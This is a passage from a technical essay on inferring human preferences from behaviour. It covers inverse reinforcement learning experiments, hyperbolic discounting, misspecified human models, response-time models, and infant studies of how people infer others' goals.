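Without the optimal start, joint training scored 2.6 percent, hardly better than a random guess. The paper reports the same score and margin of error for all twelve demonstrators and doesn't explain why, so the individual figures may contain a mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, because a variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards also did badly without the optimal start. It averaged −3.9 percent, and its results did vary between demonstrators.

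The network that earned almost nothing predicted behaviour best, so an engineer who chose between these learners by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worthless reward function. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards and checked how often each learner predicted the demonstrator's next action. Joint training was right about 69 percent of the time without the optimal start and 61 percent with it. The exact planner was right only 24 percent of the time, although it recovered the most useful rewards from noise-free demonstrators. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers all three figures.

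Starting from an optimal planner helped because gradient descent moves in small steps that improve the fit. The nearest good fits are slightly biased planners with roughly correct rewards. To reach the negated pair, training would have to change the planner from maximizing reward to minimizing it, and halfway through that change its predictions would be terrible. Both pairs fit the demonstrations equally well, so the starting point determines which one training finds. The starting point therefore acts as a normative assumption that people mostly pursue what they want, which the researchers introduced by simulating optimal agents.

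Nobody had set the strength of this assumption deliberately. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that it depends on details such as how long training runs and how large the steps are. He suggested an explicit penalty for moving the weights away from those of an optimal planner. Shah replied that starting from an optimal planner was just the first idea he had tried, and agreed that a penalty would be easier to control.

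The experiment also did not show how close to optimal a person has to be for the inferred reward to be right. For each of the standard models, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a person's policy can differ from the model without making the inferred reward wrong.

Starting training with an optimal planner also favours one explanation when the evidence fits more than one. The perfectionist judges the risk of lateness correctly, so an optimal planner can already explain the late essays as a perfectionist's. Nothing in training then pushes the planner towards the optimist's misjudgement, even if the student really is an optimist. Starting this way keeps an assistant from working directly against people, but the assistant will mistake some of their errors for preferences.

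### Whether approximate planning cancelled the benefit

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network as the planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases. To support this, they replaced the network with value iteration, slightly smoothed so that gradient descent could work through it, and inferred the optimal demonstrator's rewards. This planner scored 98.1, compared with the 86.9 they report in the text for the algorithm with known rewards and 86.2 for joint training from an optimal start.

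The 86.2 appears to be a mistake. In the paper's full results, joint training scored 88.5 on this demonstrator, and 86.2 is the score for the variant that alternates between planner and rewards. The correction narrows the gap from 11.9 points to 9.6, which changes little.

The choice of demonstrator matters more. The exact planner assumes a nearly optimal person, and this comparison gave it an optimal one. Across all twelve demonstrators it averaged 71.9, well below joint training. On the six without noise, five of them biased, it still scored higher than joint training, 96 to 87, so the researchers' claim holds for those. On the six with noise it scored lower, 48 to 86. The experiment had no exact planner that accounted for noise, so it doesn't establish whether exact planning would have scored higher there too.

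The separate averages also suggest that joint training improved mostly by learning how noisy the demonstrators were, and learned less about their biases than its overall score implies. It did no better on noise-free demonstrators than the same network frozen as an optimal planner, and beat the frozen Boltzmann network by only one point on noisy ones. A designer who knew only whether each demonstrator was noisy, and chose the matching standard assumption, would have averaged 85.7, almost the same as joint training.

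The algorithm with known rewards gave the clearest sign that a network had learned a bias. It scored 98.5 and 98.8 on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where no other method scored above 83.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much a learner could gain from modelling biases correctly if approximation weren't a problem. They used simulated tasks small enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly, and gave the learner the planner instead of having it learn one. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping one's initial beliefs. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

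A bias can even make behaviour more informative. In their driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the driver's behaviour gave almost no evidence about which one was true. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead merged or overtook depending on how much they valued speed. A good human model could therefore help a lot, and the 2019 network's small gain was only a small part of that potential benefit. Better networks could achieve more, but they would still need something to exclude the negated pair.

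### Learning the planners of real people

Researchers can check inferred rewards against the true ones when the demonstrators are simulated, but not when they are real people. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method models each person as having several planners that look different distances ahead but share one reward function, and learns which planners to rely on in each situation. This restricts the planner far more than a general network does, because only the depth of planning can vary.

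The method predicted 65 percent of actions on the road and 72 percent on the highway, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method that assumes people plan over the whole future. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, did better than both, at 69 and 79 percent. Given the gridworld results, better prediction is weak evidence of a better reward function. Kim and colleagues also report that their inferred rewards correlate with the standard method's at about 0.75 and 0.86, but both methods could still be wrong.

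Their other check uses evidence from outside the task. People whose planning depth varied less between situations reported more anxiety on a questionnaire. The correlation was about −0.3, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. Such independent evidence could help show whether an inferred planner matches how people actually plan, but so far it is limited.

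Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, instead assume that the rewards are known and infer what simulated drivers tend to overlook. They could recover a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars, which carry ten times the penalty if hit. In their model, people pay attention to whatever would bring a large penalty if missed, and this mostly overrides a bias against noticing parked cars. So even when the rewards are known, behaviour can reveal little about a bias that would matter a great deal if it were not overridden.

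### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that the planner stays fixed during learning. But people improve with practice, and how they improve is evidence of what they want. If a student hands in the first three essays late and the next seven on time, the early lateness was probably a mistake. The perfectionist would have kept handing essays in late. This inference assumes that better judgement changed the student's behaviour and that the student's wants stayed the same.

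*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses such changes directly. An observer sees successive versions of an agent's policy and looks for the reward function that explains each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the agent's actions, but assumes the agent learns by gradient descent with small steps of a known size. Both methods assume a known learning rule instead of a known planner.

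*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes less about how the person learns, which leaves most of the reward function undetermined. In one example, a film service's user is still discovering which genres they like. Watching a thriller every night is optimal if the user enjoys only thrillers, but also if they enjoy every genre equally. The service can still make good recommendations by repeating the user's last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this loses at most 1 more in total reward than the user loses while learning.

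The service can learn more if the user's choices approach Boltzmann rationality. The estimated reward of genre a after t nights is then

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) log pₜ(a) + constant,

where pₜ(a) is the share of earlier nights on which the user chose a. With β = 1, a user who picks thrillers on 80 percent of nights and comedies on 20 percent values a thriller by about 1.4 more. The early nights of experimenting distort these shares, but the distortion fades if the user's own estimates approach the truth quickly enough.

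The proof therefore covers only errors that fade with experience, and an optimist may learn nothing from ten late essays.

### Where a brain-like learner would start

The gridworld researchers could initialise their planner to be optimal because it was a separate network whose function they knew. Steven Byrnes describes a brain-like AGI as starting with no concept of a person, so programmers would have no human planner to initialise. If the AGI learned its model of human decisions from random weights by being trained to predict, the closest case in the experiment would be joint training without the optimal initialisation, which predicted well but learned a useless reward. The comparison is loose because such an AGI would have much more evidence than a set of routes through grids.

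If the system instead reused its own planner to predict people's choices, it would start from a planner that pursues rewards, much as the gridworld network did.

The starting point's influence would also have to last, since a brain-like system would keep learning for as long as it ran. The system might never reach the negated pair, because the models in between make bad predictions. But a model of the student can change gradually from the perfectionist to the optimist without changing any prediction, if the value of revision falls, the value of punctuality rises and the risk that the student perceives shrinks in the right proportions. Prediction errors would never push the model back, so other pressures in training could move it either way. A penalty like the one Filan suggested would hold the model near its starting point, but programmers could apply it only after finding the part of the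 world-model that represents how people plan.

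## Statistical methods that assume a short list of biases

The gridworld network could represent almost any planner, so training alone was not enough to find a sensible one. Statistical methods usually avoid this problem by restricting the planner in advance. The researcher writes a formula for human decisions with a few parameters, such as how impatient a person is, and infers those parameters together with the reward function.

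### Impatience and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that people can fail in two ways, by having false beliefs and by making plans that they later abandon. The model explains abandoned plans by *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward at delay D by 1 + kD, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which feels like $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which feels like $3.23. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is available immediately, so the person switches to it.

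The discounting formula doesn't specify how people plan around their own impatience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits a step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the person has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Three people with the same preferences and the same impatience can therefore act differently. A naive person buys the membership but doesn't exercise, a sophisticated one foresees this and never buys it, and a resolute one buys it and sticks to the plan.

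Evans and colleagues describe a person by a reward function, initial beliefs, a level of impatience, a level of Boltzmann noise and a type, which is patient, naive or sophisticated. The learner starts by treating every value in a limited range as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to infer all five properties together. In one of their examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. The learner infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist the donuts.

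In another example, someone eats donuts on two trips out of three, and on the other takes a long detour around the donut shop to reach the café. The learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café, and a higher one if its prior makes very noisy people unlikely. A learner whose models don't include time-inconsistent planning infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. If the detour also leads past a closed noodle shop, the person may have wanted noodles and falsely believed the shop was open.

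Evans and colleagues exclude the degenerate decompositions by restricting both the planner and the reward function. No planner in this family ignores the reward function or minimizes it, which rules out the indifferent and negated decompositions. The greedy decomposition is ruled out because it needs a separate reward for every step the person takes, and here only restaurants carry rewards.

### A party on the evening before a deadline

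Suppose that on Monday a friend invites the student to a party on Thursday, the evening before an essay is due. Accepting is binding, but a student who declines can still turn up. The party is worth 5 on Thursday. Staying in to finish the essay is worth 8, but only on Friday, when the student hands it in. The student is naive and values a reward of size V that is D days away at V/(1 + D).

On Monday, the essay is worth 8/5 = 1.6 and the party 5/4 = 1.25, so the student declines. On Thursday, the essay is worth 8/2 = 4 and the party 5/1 = 5, so the student goes after all. This happens ten weeks in a row.

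Two learners observe the student, and both assume that the student cares only about the party and the essay. One assumes Boltzmann rationality without discounting. If the student preferred the essay, this learner would have to treat every Thursday's choice as a mistake. The behavior is more likely if the student much prefers the party, because going on Thursday is then almost certain. Either reply on Monday is equally likely, since declining doesn't stop the student from going. Ten such weeks still have a probability below one in a thousand, but the learner has no better explanation, so it infers that the student cares less about the essay than the party. Exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same factor for each day of delay, wouldn't help, because it doesn't allow preferences to reverse.

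The other learner includes hyperbolic discounting. It infers that the essay is worth between 1.25 and 2 times as much as the party, because at a lower value the student would have accepted on Monday, and at a higher value the student would have stayed in on Thursday. With β = 10 and the true values, the student's choices over these ten weeks have a probability of about 74 percent.

The discounting learner does much better, but it also relies on its assumption about where the rewards are. We can compare the true reward function, A, with a rival, B.

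| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Declining the invitation on Monday | 0 | 0.35 |
| Going to the party on Thursday | 5 | 5 |
| Working on the essay on Thursday | 0 | 4 |
| Handing in the essay on Friday | 8 | 0 |

Under B, the student enjoys saying no and enjoys writing, but doesn't care about handing the essay in. Declining is worth 0.35 more than accepting, the same gap as under A (1.6 versus 1.25). On Thursday, the party is worth 5 and the essay 4, also as under A. The Boltzmann formula therefore gives each choice the same probability under B as under A. B also fits the student's choices whether or not the student discounts, because each of its rewards arrives as soon as the student acts. But a patient assistant that had learned A would help the student stay in on Thursday, while one that had learned B would send the student to the party.

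If the student's wants stay the same, an experimenter could separate A from B by moving the deadline, since a longer wait for the reward makes the essay less attractive only under A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) show in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that if rewards may change over time, infinitely many reward functions fit any behaviour. They address this by preferring rewards that change as rarely as possible or that combine only a few features. But their planner uses exponential discounting, so a true reversal of this kind would have to be modelled as a change in what the student wants.

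Skalse and Abate prove that rivals like B exist for every reward function in almost any task of limited length, even if the learner knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data. The rival produces the same behaviour in the impatient person as the original, but has a different best policy for a planner that discounts the next step differently. Knowing the person's bias is therefore not enough for an assistant to work out how to act without that bias.

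### What economists can recover

Economists face the same problem in models of *dynamic discrete choice*, in which people repeatedly choose from a short menu and each choice affects later ones. Rawat and Rust explain that, under the standard assumptions, choice frequencies reveal only differences in value between actions:

log[π(a|s)/π(a′|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

If the student goes to the party on 73 percent of Thursdays, going is worth about 1 more than staying in, measured in units of noise. The formula doesn't show how much of that difference comes from the party itself, from later consequences or from false beliefs about them.

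When a person chooses between two actions in each of ten situations, their behaviour supplies ten numbers. Rawat and Rust count 211 in the model, 200 of which describe what the person believes each action leads to. Economists usually remove those 200 by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They often assume a discount factor too. An anchor action then fixes the remaining rewards exactly.

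An economist who assumes rational expectations, meaning that the student judges the risk correctly, would mistake the optimist in the late-essay example for the perfectionist. The optimist keeps revising whenever the harshness of the penalty times the risk is below 1.5, so the economist would conclude that the improvement from another evening is worth 1.5 times the ordinary penalty. The improvement is worth only a sixth of that penalty to the optimist, so the estimate is nine times the true value.

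Anderson and colleagues reverse the assumption in their tennis study. They fix the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infer the servers' beliefs. Rawat and Rust note that this also required restricting the form those beliefs could take.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show why knowing an agent's reward isn't enough to predict its decisions in new circumstances. Their example is a medical AI that knows the effect of each treatment on the patients it sees and always picks the one it believes is best. Two causal models of the disease fit everything observers see. But if patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the AI would choose opposite treatments depending on which model it holds. Observers can sometimes still rule out a decision, especially if the new circumstances were common among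 earlier patients.

The economist can still make some predictions when the rewards are unidentified. If a university raises the late penalty by an amount whose value to the student is known, the economist can add the same term to every candidate reward function. The candidates still differ only by shaping, so they all predict the same response. If the university instead changes what an action leads to, for example by letting students revise after submission, the candidates' predictions can differ. Their predictions of what the student would do with a better planner can also differ, as A's and B's do, and an assistant needs those predictions most.

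### When the true planner is not on the list

So far, the true planner has belonged to the learner's family. If it doesn't, the model is *misspecified*. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a woman who has nine days to do some tedious work and leaves it until the last day. A learner that assumes she is optimal apart from noise becomes very confident by the sixth day that she doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the learner attributes all her behavior to noise and returns roughly to its initial beliefs. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

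Adding discounting fixes this case, but people go wrong in many other ways. If the model leaves out forgetting, someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it may look like someone who enjoys resetting passwords. Predictive accuracy may not expose such errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person likes boring tasks predicts 99 percent of the actions correctly, and can be more accurate than a model that includes the goal but gets some details of the planning wrong.

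*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct human model can still give a badly wrong reward function. The proof covers tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any human model and any set of observed actions, it constructs a true human whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's in every situation. Each observed action is the one this human was most likely to take, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

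The construction changes the human's choice probabilities only in extremely narrow windows around the observed actions. In the illustration, a person whose reward parameter is nearly zero is a billion times more likely to choose an action inside one such window than the model predicts. The window is so narrow that the overall probabilities barely change, but the learner's only observation falls inside it.

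Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to have biases this contrived. If the choice probabilities are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters, the expected squared error is at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the human and the model,

where c measures the strength of the log-concavity, and the divergence measures how badly the model predicts the human's actions. The condition implies roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action attractive again. It sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

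The guarantee can also be very loose. Suppose there are four actions, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the model assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for a person whose true factor is 0.8. Hong and colleagues' formula then gives an upper limit of 40 on the divergence, which could never exceed about 21 in such a task anyway.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In simulated grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error grew steadily with the error in the human model, without sudden jumps. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a network to imitate them. The inferred reward improved as they mixed more of this imitation into a near-optimal human model. But the learner had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad, and the theory assumes that perfect data would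 identify the reward.

Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), finding that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives one reason. If shaping the reward leaves a model's predictions unchanged, as with Boltzmann rationality, then assuming the wrong discount factor can yield a reward function with the wrong best policy. These results don't contradict those of Hong and colleagues, who set aside the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate study. An assistant that learns from ordinary behaviour would have to deal with that ambiguity.

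### Overestimating how rational people are

Even with the Boltzmann formula, a designer can choose the wrong value for the rationality coefficient, β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone chooses the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward function, a learner with β = 1 gives this choice a probability of 27 percent, while a learner with β = 10 gives it about 1 in 22,000. One mistake can therefore lead the second learner to almost rule out the true reward function. If the person never makes a mistake, a learner that sets β too low is only less certain than it could be, and the true reward function still fits the data as well as any other.

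Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by telling simulated people which rewards to pursue. They collected five responses for each of four known reward functions, then inferred a new reward function from five more responses. When people were very noisy, using the estimated β worked much better than using the common default of β = 1 and almost as well as using the true value.

They also tried it on people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with optimism. Under a Boltzmann planner, no reward function they sampled came close to explaining extremely optimistic behaviour, while nearly all of them explained extremely short-sighted behaviour equally well. In the extremely short-sighted case, the learner still did worse than one that knew the bias.

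In a study with seven real users, slippery controls made it hard to demonstrate a route, but comparing two routes was easy. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study is small, and the calibration assumes that people adopt an assigned reward and pursue it as competently as their own goals. The gridworld algorithm with known rewards relied on a similar assumption.

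### How long people take to choose

Response times can help show how strong a preference is. If a student always picks tea over coffee, the choices alone don't show whether the student dislikes coffee or only slightly prefers tea, but quick choices suggest a strong preference. In the *drift-diffusion* model, evidence for the two options builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one of them, and it builds up faster when the preference is stronger.

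Count choosing the better option as +1 and choosing the worse one as −1. In the simplest version of the model,

average choice / average time = v/a,

where v is the speed at which evidence builds up and a is the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a speed of 1, the person picks the better option 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. Doubling the speed raises the share only to 98 percent, but cuts the average time to 0.48. Once choices are nearly unanimous, times carry much of the remaining information about strength.

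*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices and times in a way that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the inferred reward. In tests on preferences between images, this method did significantly better than learning from choices alone. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) doesn't require the drift-diffusion model, but still assumes that the ratio of average choice to average time belongs to a known family of formulas. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses times as a signal of preference strength without modelling their full distribution, and discusses complications in the link between time and strength. The simple version above assumes that the threshold stays the same from one question to the next, and that the recorded time excludes time spent reading the question or distracted.

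Response times might separate the optimist from the perfectionist. In every course, the optimist sees exactly a third as much advantage in another evening of revision as the perfectionist does, so the optimist should take longer to decide. But if the optimist's evidence builds up three times as fast for the same difference in value, the two students take equally long. A student who hates what they choose, and whose evidence builds towards the worse option, would also take the same time as an ordinary student. Response times therefore help a learner only if the relationship between value and decision speed is already known.

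### Whether a brain-like learner would have such a list

A brain-like AGI that learned its world-model from scratch wouldn't start with a human discounting formula, but it might discover something like one. People break diets, savings plans and promises to finish essays in similar ways, and a single impatience parameter predicts all of these more compactly than a separate reward like B for each. A learner that prefers compact explanations would therefore have a reason to favour discounting, but compactness would give it no reason to reject the negated version.

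*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists adding detail by hand and learning from data as two ways to make human models more accurate. A large learned model is more likely to contain the true human planner than a formula with five parts. But it contains many planners that fit the same behaviour with different rewards, so behaviour no longer determines the unique answer that Hong and colleagues' guarantee assumes. Nobody would know whether the learned model's choice probabilities were log-concave, either.

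A designer could try to combine the two by adding a small, fixed human model and using the learned world-model only to supply its inputs, such as which options the student noticed and when the benefits of each would come. The small model would still depend on those inputs. In the party example, if the world-model represented the value of an essay as the pleasure of writing it rather than the result on Friday, even a correct discounting formula would lead to B.

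## How people infer each other's wants

People face the same problem as the learner in the theorem, yet they often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which a designer might hope to find and give to a machine. But people could also agree because they grew up among neighbours who explained behaviour in similar ways, and so learned the same lessons.

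### Three chocolate sales

Stuart Armstrong illustrates the agreement with three chocolate sales. In the first, which follows the anchoring experiment, buyers look at the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for some chocolates, and then name the price they would actually pay. Buyers with high digits name higher prices. In the second sale, one seller is polite and another is very rude, and Armstrong predicts that buyers will offer the rude one less. In the third, one batch of chocolates is delicious and the other disgusting, and he predicts that buyers will pay more for the delicious one. He did not run the last two experiments, but both predictions seem safe.

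Suppose the price goes from $10 to $15 in all three. The records then have the same form, since one detail changes and the price changes with it. But almost everyone would call the first difference a bias and the third a preference. People would argue about the second, because rudeness doesn't alter the chocolate but may be a good reason to shop elsewhere.

Looking for rationality wouldn't sort the sales this way, because a buyer who wants to pay close to the last number they heard is rational to pay more after a high one. *The practical other*, a philosophical article, criticises the theory that we understand people by crediting them with rationality, objecting that we usually make sense of an action through whatever makes it desirable, such as being fun or relieving somebody's distress. Chocolate is more desirable if it tastes good, but not if the buyer has just heard a high number. People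 therefore seem to sort the sales using assumptions about both which wants are likely and how people pursue them.

### People as inverse planners

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a mathematical account of how people infer goals. They begin with a woman who is walking down a street when she suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically, or she may have changed her mind. She may also have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be on her way to the next one. On their account, an observer imagines how someone with each goal would plan, and then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

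P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) P(goal | environment).

The first factor on the right is the observer's human model. Baker and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula for it, with a small penalty for every step until the agent reaches its goal. Engineers use much the same method to infer rewards, but Baker and colleagues use it as a theory of how ordinary people reason about each other.

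Suppose the woman starts halfway between a distant café to the north and a distant library to the south, each step costs 1, and β is 1. If she wants the café, a step south costs her 2 more than a step north, because she has to walk back. She therefore steps north with 88 percent probability. After three steps north, an observer who began with even odds is more than 99 percent sure that she wants the café. Then she takes three steps south. If the observer assumes that she has kept one goal throughout, the steps cancel and the odds are even again. An observer who allows a 10 percent chance that she switches goals before each new step is 97 percent sure that she wants the library, and finds the whole walk more than 18 times as probable as the first observer does. Both observers use the same planner and disagree only because they make different assumptions about whether her goal can change.

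To test the account, Baker and colleagues showed people animated agents moving through simple mazes. They asked people what an agent's goal was as it moved, what its goal had been earlier, and what it would do next. They compared the answers with models that allowed a fixed goal, changing goals or subgoals, and with a simple rule based on the agent's motion. They report that inverse planning predicted people's judgements with "surprising quantitative accuracy", and that people considered different kinds of goals in different situations.

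This is good evidence about how people judge, but it doesn't show that they judge correctly. An animated dot doesn't want anything, so the researchers could compare their models only with people's opinions. The model also assumes that agents know the whole maze and treats any remaining error as random noise, so it couldn't explain the ten late essays by optimism, which most people would at least consider.

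Other models allow for more kinds of mistake. The model Evans and colleagues used to explain Alice's stop at the donut shop also infers wants from actions, but it assumes that people may plan impatiently or from false beliefs. Hula and colleagues (2015), cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, modelled how players of simple economic games infer how far ahead their opponents plan and how impulsive they are. In such models, the observer starts with a list of possible mistakes supplied by the modeller.

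Expecting people to act efficiently can also help an observer notice a mistake. *Perceptual teleology* gives the example of someone who reaches straight for an object despite an obstacle, which suggests that they haven't seen the obstacle. But this works only if the observer is already confident about what the person is reaching for.

### What infants expect

Infants can't say what they think others want, so psychologists measure how long they look, on the assumption that they look longer at events that surprise them. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method to argue that one-year-olds treat moving figures as rational agents. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reviews this experiment and a later one that included nine-month-olds. Infants watched a ball jump over an obstacle to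 reach another ball until their interest faded. After the researchers removed the obstacle, infants looked longer when the ball repeated its jump, which now had no purpose, than when it took a new, straight path. They did not look longer at the jump if the obstacle had stood behind the ball from the start, so that the jump had never been necessary.

Older infants also take a person's circumstances into account when they copy an action. Csibra describes a study in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants later used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders. Apparently, they took her full hands as the reason she had used her forehead.

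Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested 60 infants in three experiments to see whether they expect agents to take only straight paths or the available path that takes the least effort. In the first, 20 infants saw a character jump over tall barriers and then face a very low one. The infants looked for 16.2 seconds when it made a high jump and 11.4 seconds when it made a low one, although the high jump was the familiar one. In another experiment, the character had previously made high jumps with nothing in its way. Infants still expected it to clear the new barrier efficiently, so they weren't simply extending its past behaviour.

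Infants also seem to infer how much an agent values a goal from the effort it makes. Liu, Ullman and colleagues, in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, assume that an infant thinks of an agent as maximising

U = R − C,

where R is the reward of reaching a goal and C is the cost of the action. An observer can then infer both from the agent's actions A:

P(R,C | A) ∝ P(A | R,C) P(R,C).

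In the first experiment, a character jumped a low barrier to reach target X but refused to jump a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach target Y but refused to jump a tall one. If jumping the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, X is worth between 1 and 2 units to the character and Y between 2 and 3. The character then stood between the two targets with no barriers. Infants looked longer when it chose X, as if they had expected it to choose Y. Two further experiments replaced the barriers with ramps and gaps, to check that infants weren't responding only to height or distance. Across all 80 infants, they looked for an average of 27.0 seconds when the character chose the less valued target and 21.6 seconds when it chose the more valued one.

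These effects are small, and critics have long suspected that they reflect noise or unfamiliar images. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of how 1,899 infants respond to surprising objects and agents. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. One test suggested that journals had favoured positive results, though another didn't, so the true effect may be smaller. Images that were merely new had an effect of similar size, but it depended on different factors, which suggests that infants respond to more than novelty. An average effect this small is weak evidence of what any particular infant expects.

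### Whether people learn the assumption

The youngest infants provide the best evidence against learning. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) tested 152 three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for things. The infants watched a hand curve over a barrier and touch a ball, which lit up. With the barrier gone, infants in the final experiment looked at the same curved reach for 12.2 seconds and at a direct one for 7.8. If the hand stopped two centimetres short and the ball lit up half a second later, they showed no preference. Infants also responded weakly and inconsistently to a hand that picked the ball up.

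*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) adds that three-month-olds learn what a reach is for from what they see, rather than starting with a fixed idea. They treated an object as the goal after seeing someone reach for it wherever it was, and a place as the goal after seeing someone reach there whatever object it held. They made neither inference from passive movements. These infants appear to assume a planner and use the reaches they see to learn the reward.

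*Knowing before doing* (Liu and Almeida, 2023) pooled data from 650 infants who couldn't yet reach. The infants' understanding of an action depended most on whether it had a visible effect upon contact and whether its goal was clear.

Experience also affects how infants interpret what other people do. A few minutes of picking up toys with Velcro mittens can lead three-month-olds to treat other people's reaches as aimed at objects. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, found that practice with a tool improved nine-month-olds' understanding of others' actions, especially among those who had been less skilled. According to *Infants infer and predict coherent event interactions*, infants look ahead to the goal of a familiar action by a human hand from about seven months, but don't do so for a mechanical claw until a few months later. We would expect this pattern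 if infants learn from their own actions and from the people around them.

Infants who succeed at three months may still have learned to expect efficient action, since they have had three months to watch their parents. The researchers who ran the light-up experiments acknowledge this, and *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* also leaves open whether the expectation is learned or innate.

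Settling that dispute wouldn't settle Armstrong and Mindermann's claim, because all these experiments measure predictions. The theorem allows an infant to learn by observation that agents take short paths to wherever they end up. The difficulty is in learning that they *want* to end up there. An infant who believed that the character in the barrier experiment hates its targets, hates Y most, and always plans against its own wishes would also expect it to choose Y, and would look longer when it chose X. Looking times can't distinguish this infant from one who believes that the character likes Y most and plans to get what it wants. Csibra doesn't claim otherwise, and argues that young infants may connect actions with goals without attributing any desires.

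Helping would reveal more about how people infer each other's wants, because a helper has to act on a view of what someone wants. But the evidence from infants is thin. In *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 12-month-olds expected a character to take a direct path to its object once a helper had cleared the way. Another experiment in the paper didn't support the idea that infants understand helping as making the other character better off.

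People need more than predictions of behaviour to infer each other's wants, but the addition may be small. A child knows from the inside that it reaches for a toy because it wants the toy, so it has examples of behaviour with known rewards, like the gridworld algorithm that scored best. If the child also assumes that other people are like itself, it can learn much of the rest, perhaps by empathetic simulation, which means briefly activating its own feelings to model someone else's. Armstrong and Mindermann would still be right that watching others isn't enough, but the assumption that others are like oneself could be the only part that isn't learned.

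A brain-like AGI would need something similar. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, any innate assumption about people must come from older parts of the brain and be crude. Liu and colleagues mention a computational model in which a primitive ability to spot "movers" helps a learner recognise hands and follow gazes. Programmers could probably write such a detector. It would identify agents, but the system would still need a basis for inferring that agents usually want what they work for.

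### Where people disagree

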